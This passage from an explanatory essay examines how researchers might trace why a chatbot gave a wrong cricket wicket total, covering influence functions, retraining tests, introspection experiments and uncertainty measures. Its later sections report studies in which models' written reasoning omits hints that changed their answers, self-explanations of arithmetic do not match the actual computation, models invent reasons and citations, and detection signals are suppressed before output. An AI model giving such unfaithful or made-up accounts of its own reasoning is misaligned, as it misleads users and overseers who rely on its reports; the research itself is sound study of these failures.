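Here $\theta^*$ is the model's actual weights. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast $f$ would rise as each weight increased, and $\nabla L$ lists the same for the loss on the document. The minus sign is there because training lowers the loss. The *Hessian* $H$ is a matrix describing how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Its inverse, $H^{-1}$, reduces the document's effect in directions where a change would greatly raise the loss on the rest of the data. The symbol $\top$ turns the first gradient from a column into a row so that the product is a single number. Adding a copy of the document corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and removing one to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

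For example, a model with only two weights might have $\nabla f = (2, 1)$, $\nabla L = (-0.5, 0.2)$, and a diagonal $H$ with entries 4 and 0.5. The influence is $-(2 \times (-0.5)/4 + 1 \times 0.2/0.5) = -0.15$, so the document makes 129 less likely. Without the Hessian, the result would be 0.8, and the document would appear to make 129 more likely.

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Grosse and colleagues therefore treated the layers as independent and approximated each layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices. They included only the weights of the MLP layers, ignored post-training, and scanned about 10 million passages, a small fraction of the training data.

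The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers stop training large models before that point. Grosse and colleagues therefore replaced $H$ with a related matrix that always has an inverse. The result then describes a small adjustment to the finished model, and may differ from what a new training run would produce.

Grosse and colleagues scaled the results so that an influence of 1 means that one more copy of a passage would multiply the probability of the reply by $e$, or about 2.7. In the eight examples they plotted, no passage reached 1 and few exceeded 0.1, enough to raise the probability by about a tenth. If these influences added up, it would take 23 passages with an influence of 0.1 to make a reply ten times as likely. They concluded that the replies they studied came from many passages together. But in the model with 22 billion weights, the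 top 1 percent of the passages they scanned supplied between 12 and 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the prompt.

Word order also mattered. A passage had a significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. If a yearbook printed the number of wickets before the bowler's name, the entry might do little to help the model answer 87 when asked about Hale.

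### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

*TRAK* (2023) defines *fact tracing* as the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to generate a given fact. Researchers usually scored a method by whether it found documents that state the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) also tested whether those documents affect the model's answer.

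"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" describes a model with 8 billion weights trained on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web. The paper compares two ways of searching all of C4 for passages behind 5,415 facts. TrackStar, the paper's own method, estimates how much each passage influenced the model, while BM25, a standard search formula, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. BM25 put a passage stating the fact in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, and TrackStar did so for 51.5 percent. However, when the finished model was trained for one more step on each retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised that probability by 0.90 points, compared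 with 0.52 for sentences labelled as stating the fact.

This extra step measures which text would change the finished model now, which may not be the text it learned the fact from. If a model learned a fact thoroughly early in training, training on the same sentence again can hardly make the answer more probable. Chang and colleagues suggest that this saturation may explain some of their results for very common facts.

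Many of the influential passages matched only part of the question. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues also looked for passages that supported the model's wrong answers to 1,592 questions. They found a passage stating the wrong answer for 28.5 percent of these questions, often because the supposedly wrong answer was also correct (Ricky Gervais is an actor as well as a comedian). Partial matches were much more common, and they think the model was often guessing from partial information. An answer of 129 for Hale would fit this pattern, although they did not study career totals.

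Their results also show how much a method's score can depend on the size of the search. They scored each method by how high the first sentence stating the fact appeared in its ranking, with 1 as a perfect score. The method from *TRAK* scored 0.401 when picking the right sentences out of about 300 others, but 0.001 when searching 19.6 million.

Influence may also help to distinguish recall from calculation. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and 40 that required simple mathematics. The answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for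 the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero.

Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others that used the same procedure, while answers to different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. If the model added 87 and 42, pages that add up other players' totals might rank highly as influences on its answers about both Hale and other bowlers. However, general cricket writing could also influence all of these answers. The models in this study also wrote out their working, which the model in the Hale example does not.

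Ruis and colleagues could have missed important documents, because their sample held only 2.5 billion tokens. With a training set of 15 trillion tokens, like that of Llama 3.1, a sample this size would have about a 1 in 6,000 chance of including a particular yearbook page.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in a model's weights need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Text search also remains better at finding documents that state a fact. In *DATE-LM* (2025), the top 50 results from BM25, a text search method, included 78 percent of the supporting examples for a Pythia model, compared with 23 percent for the best of the other methods.

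Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates by removing facts from the training data. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and found which facts it had learned. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both things it connected, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless the name was very common. Then they trained a second model on what was left.

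The share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent, but there was a larger change in which facts it got right. The second model failed to learn 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first had learned, and got about 160 others right that the first had got wrong. Some of this change may be chance, because there was only one model of each kind and their data was shuffled separately. Even so, the second model answered most of the 660 correctly without having been trained on the sentences that supported them. Choosing from a list of candidates may have made it easier to answer from general patterns.

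Sindlinger and colleagues examined the ten sentences that an influence method ranked highest for the facts that did depend on the missing sentences. Only 19 percent of these top-ranked sentences mentioned both names, while 66 percent mentioned just one. Very short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, apparently because the method's adjustment for length gives a single name more weight. In the Hale example, a list of influential sentences might be full of match headings that name Northshire but give no totals.

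Estimates of a single document's influence can also miss the effect of a group. If fifty reports give Cole's total as 124, removing one may not change the answer about Hale, while removing all fifty could. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this kind of redundancy among the limits of influence functions.

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage directly. They trained 32 GPT-2 models with 124 million weights and inserted a 194-token passage into the training data of some of them at step 200 of 9,536. One passage was about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training data, and another was about an invented person. Fifty steps later, models that had seen one passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage.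 A yearbook entry that a model saw only once, early in training, might likewise leave no measurable trace of Hale's 87. A larger model might retain more, and so might one that saw the entry near the end of training.

Chang and colleagues' index of compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) proposes storing each number as a single bit, which would shrink an index with the same number of entries to about 3 terabytes, but its retraining tests used only GPT-2. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues estimate influence by adjusting the model to make its own output more or less likely and measuring how its loss on each training document changes. They still describe finding the most influential data as a fundamental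 open problem.

### What the result might look like for Hale

If the investigator measured influence on the probability of 129 alone, many documents would score highly just because they make any wicket total more likely. She could instead measure their influence on the lead of 129 over 87, much as Sindlinger and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

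| Documents | Number | Effect of each on the lead of 129 | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook entry with Hale's 87 | 1 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Table with Hale's one-day 42 | 1 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Reports with Cole's or Marsh's totals | 40 | +0.008 | +0.32 |
| Scorecards of other bowlers | 20,000 | +0.00004 | +0.80 |

The table with the 42 would rank first among the documents that support 129, but it supplies less than 2 percent of the total support. The 20,000 scorecards together supply 70 percent, though each one contributes very little. If she retrained the model without any of them, the answer might change, but so would much of what the model had learned about cricket. She could describe the kinds of documents that supported 129 but couldn't name one as its source. The combined effects in the table are also accurate only if the separate effects add up, which they may not do when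 documents repeat one another.

### Why outsiders can't check most chatbots

A text search requires the training data, and an influence estimate requires the weights too. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude publish neither for the models that run those chatbots. *HALoGEN* (2025) traced false statements from 14 language models back to training data, but many of the models' developers had not released their data, so it relied on searches of widely used public collections. If the investigator found Cole's 124 in such a collection, she would know that a model could have learned it there, but not whether this chatbot did.

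The developer could run these checks itself. Liu and colleagues note that their search works for any model if the company that runs the model has the full training data. Estimating influence would take much more computation. According to Ruis and colleagues, ranking all the training documents for a single question takes about as much computation as pretraining.

### Looking the answer up

A fan who only wants the right number can turn on web search and ask again. The chatbot might find the yearbook, answer 87 and link to the page. But the model now has the page in its prompt, so the new answer doesn't explain why it gave 129 from its weights alone. Liu and colleagues similarly distinguish their tool, which looks for matches after the model has answered, from search systems that supply documents beforehand.

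A model may also link to a page it did not use. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model credited a tool's output in about half of the cases where that output had not affected its answer. The fan should therefore check that the page gives the total for the right Hale and the right kind of match.

A web search for the chatbot's figure can also mislead, because it may return pages written after the model's training ended. If the fan had posted the 129 on a cricket forum, a later search could turn up that post, which would seem to confirm the number.

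## Why the model's own account of the number is unreliable

The easiest way to investigate the 129 is to ask the chatbot, "Where did you get 129?" It will probably reply immediately and fluently. It might name a Northshire almanac, defend the figure and add a remark about Hale's best seasons, or apologise and say that it mixed up two players.

The model would predict each of these replies the same way it predicted the 129, but from a text that now includes the follow-up question. It still has no record of its training documents to consult, so it can name an almanac that doesn't exist.

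Some of the earlier computation is still available, though. While the model processes the follow-up question, its attention heads can use the vectors at earlier positions, including the position where it computed the logits for 129. Those vectors may contain information about Hale's 87, his 42 or whatever else favoured the number. They don't record the random draw that picked 129 over 124, because sampling happens after the last layer. If the fan pastes the answer into a chat with a different model, that model will be explaining a number it didn't compute.

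The model is likely to apologize for mixing up two players whatever produced the 129, because people often write this sort of apology when someone questions a figure. Of the model's replies, this one is the most tempting to believe, since it admits a mistake and resembles a real possibility, that the model combined digits from Cole's and Marsh's totals. We don't know how often the model would apologize this way after a real mix-up or without one, but suppose we start with a 20 percent chance that it combined the totals. If it would give this apology 60 percent of the time regardless of the cause, the chance stays at 20 percent. If it would give it 60 percent of the time after a real mix-up and 30 percent of the time otherwise, the chance rises only to 33 percent.

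The fan could test the model's account by opening a new chat and writing, "You told me that Hale took 141 wickets. Where did you get that?" If the reply cites an almanac or apologizes for a mix-up, the model has explained a number it never gave.

Answering "Where did you get 129?" takes several abilities. A model might be able to judge that the figure is uncertain but not report how it computed the number, or do both but not name a source. The evidence for these abilities varies considerably.

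### How Claude describes its own addition

The clearest example of a wrong account is Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the sum in one word, and the model answered 95. When they asked it to explain briefly how it got that, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The attribution graph for the 95 instead showed the two parallel paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. The researchers had made the graph from this same conversation, so the wording of their question had not made the model switch to the school method.

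The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating the many explanations in its training text by people who carry the one. It learned to add through small changes to its weights that improved its predictions, and nothing in that process required its explanation to match its method.

The model's account also describes a valid way to add 36 and 59, so a reader who checked every step would find no error. This is a single example from a small model released in 2024, and the graph captures only part of what the model did. The example still shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from unrelated processes. In Hale's case, the answer is wrong and there is no standard method to repeat, so the model has even less to guide its explanation.

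### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model predicts its answer from all the text so far, including its own working, so reasoning written before the answer can influence it, but an explanation written afterwards can't. If the chatbot had written "87 plus 42 is 129" before answering, an investigator could alter that line and see whether the answer changed to match. Lanham and colleagues tried such edits on Claude models, cutting the reasoning short or adding mistakes to it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that the effect on the final answer varied substantially from task to task.

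A model's written reasoning can also leave out something that influenced its answer. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step reasoning did not mention the cues.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on *reasoning models*, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of them and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The reasoning that omitted the hint was longer, on average, than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking explanation could not be assumed to be complete.

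Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers.

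These percentages depend heavily on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user, two of the scoring methods gave the same result little more often than they would by chance. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young cites, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

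A model's explanation can also omit the real reason for its answer when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for this on ordinary questions, partly by checking whether models gave the same answer to two opposite questions. In the cricket example, a model might agree that Cole took more wickets than Marsh, then agree in another chat that Marsh took more than Cole, and give a neat argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

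A hint is easy to report because it is in the prompt and the model could quote it. But associations in the weights probably made 129 likely. The model can't quote these, and it might have no way to describe them even if it acknowledged every hint.

### Planted thoughts

Other experiments test whether models can report anything about their activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the internal state it describes, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state from its own earlier output. It must also represent the state internally before putting it into words.

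Suppose the chatbot explained that it had added 87 and 42. This explanation could be true and still fail the other conditions. If the fan's follow-up question had mentioned both totals, the model could have noticed that they add up to 129, as anyone reading the chat could.

Lindsey planted concepts in models so that he would know the right answer when he tested them. He recorded a model's activations when it was asked about a word such as "dust", subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream during a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 percent of trials. It reported the injection before it had written the word, so it had not inferred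 the injection from its own output. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect anything.

Most attempts failed. After one injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Results also depended on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies showed signs of introspection. A fan who asks about Hale's wickets also gives the model no such explanation.

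One of his experiments resembles the question about the 129. Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. But when he injected the concept of bread into its activations at positions before the forced answer, it more often replied that the word was intentional. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word.

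The model then made up a reason why bread had come to mind, although a researcher had put the word there. Similarly, if a chatbot insists that it meant to write 129, its earlier activations may well support that claim, but its explanation for choosing that number could still be invented.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of its coherent replies, but it named the right concept at most 13.9 percent of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 replies that named a wrong concept, 74.8 percent guessed "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess.

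The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whereas partial access to the injected concept should have produced guesses related to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without identifying what it is, and then fill in the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of how people explain their own behaviour. The models also found it much harder to name the concept when the injection stopped before they began to reply. A follow-up question about the 129 is closer to this case, because the computation that produced the number is already over.

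Their control questions show that such a test can easily mislead. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen also reported feeling that it had hands in 29 percent of trials, and it agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than it gave either of these answers, but at many other layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself.

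The same gap between detecting and naming appears in models that process images. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B claimed to detect 61 percent of injected concepts and 9 percent of random vectors, but named the right concept in only 3.3 percent of trials.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions whether a model that detects a change to its activations is introspecting. It reports that models could not reliably tell such a change from a change to the text they were reading, which suggests that they were responding to anything unusual. It also re-examines an experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input text did equally well, so the models' success did not show that they had special access to their own activations.

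Some evidence suggests that models detect more than they report. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection in the middle layers of three open models weakened in the final layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in replies that denied any injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed them. Reading this signal requires access to the model's weights, so a fan would see only the denial.

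### What reaches the words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a reason why models can report some of their internal states and not others. They developed the *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer $\ell$, it measures how a small change to the residual stream there would affect the final layer, at the same position or any later one, averaged over a thousand prompts:

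$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial x_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Applying this matrix and then the unembedding matrix to an activation gives a list of the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the part of the activations that the lens picks out.

When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "soccer" just before the model named it. When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". To test whether this part of the activations is special, they split the vectors for many concepts into the component inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most probable answers in 59 percent of trials,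 compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

A model holds a great deal of useful information that it can't easily put into words. In one test, the model had to continue a passage with lines of even width, which requires keeping track of how many characters each line contains. It broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered "46". Swapping the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke its lines.

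Asking the question brought the count into the part of the activations that the model can report. Asking "How did you get 129?" might likewise prompt the model to assemble an answer from what it can put into words, through a different process from the one that produced the number.

It is hard to say which side of this divide a wicket total would fall on. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, so the steps of a silent calculation can enter the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the work, lists simple fact recall among the things that mostly bypass the J-space. But suppressing the J-space also made the model much worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Patterns for number words were weak in the lens, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens fails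 to detect them. Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models.

### Training models to report

Some researchers are trying to train models to report accurately on how they produce their answers. Lindsey describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights for several attributes. The models could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved their reports.

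*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate reports of this kind can emerge with long enough training on the choices alone. As training continued, the model's representation of its preferences moved to earlier layers, where its existing mechanisms for verbalizing information could apparently access it. In models that reported their preferences accurately, the choice and the report also depended on more similar parts of the network. Researchers could check for this similarity to decide whether to trust a report without first working out what the model had done.

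*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level internal signals on a task designed to let researchers verify how the reports were produced. It does not settle whether a model has any special access to itself without such training. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines the broader question of whether a model can learn to describe its internal mechanisms, and whether it can do so better than another model trained to explain it.

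All of this depends on having correct reports to train on or test against. The researchers in Plunkett's experiment knew the right proportions because they had chosen them. To teach a chatbot to explain its wicket totals, a developer would first need to know how it had produced many of them, and attribution graphs can't reliably show that.

### How sure the model is

Models are better at judging whether an answer is likely to be right. Lindsey cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on questions in a suitable format, and that developers could fine-tune a model to predict whether it knew an answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to express its confidence in words, and its estimates remained moderately well calibrated on new kinds of question. The cricket test also supports this, since GPT-5.6 Sol made very few errors when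 it was free to decline.

A model can flag an answer as doubtful without examining the computation that produced it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features that recognise a familiar name appear to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person or thing named.

The fan can also estimate the model's uncertainty by asking the original question in ten new chats and comparing the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which was enough to show that it was guessing. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same chat doesn't work as well, because the 129 is already in the text and influences the reply.

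*Semantic entropy* turns this comparison into a number. The method groups the replies by meaning, so that "129" and "He took 129 wickets" count as the same answer, and calculates

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of replies in group $c$. The result is zero if every reply means the same thing, and it rises as the replies spread over more answers. Without the grouping, harmless differences of wording would look like uncertainty.

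Suppose a hundred people ask about Hale. These invented results show what the measure can and can't detect:

| Replies | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 38 × 129, 23 × 124, 19 × 87, 14 × 139, 6 × 42 | 1.47 | Wrong |
| 95 × 129, 5 × 87 | 0.20 | Wrong |
| 95 × 87, 5 × 129 | 0.20 | Right |

The first row is a clear warning. The other two rows have the same entropy, although one model is nearly always wrong and the other nearly always right. A model would give 129 almost every time if it regularly added Hale's two totals or if it had learned the number from a misprint. A low temperature can also produce this consistency.

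High entropy can also be misleading. If the fan had asked only for Hale's wickets, half the replies might give 87 for first-class matches and half 129 for both formats. The entropy would be 0.69, even though each answer would be correct for one reading of the question.

### Naming the source

The fan asks for the source, which is the part a model is least equipped to answer from its weights. It may have learned that a particular yearbook covers Northshire cricket, or even that the yearbook gives Hale 87 wickets, but it can recall, confuse or combine these associations like any others.

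A model can produce a plausible citation as easily as a plausible number. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper that other people wrote. A model could cite an almanac in the same way, with the right county, a sensible year and a page number.

If the chatbot does name a real yearbook, the fan can at least look Hale up in it and find the 87.
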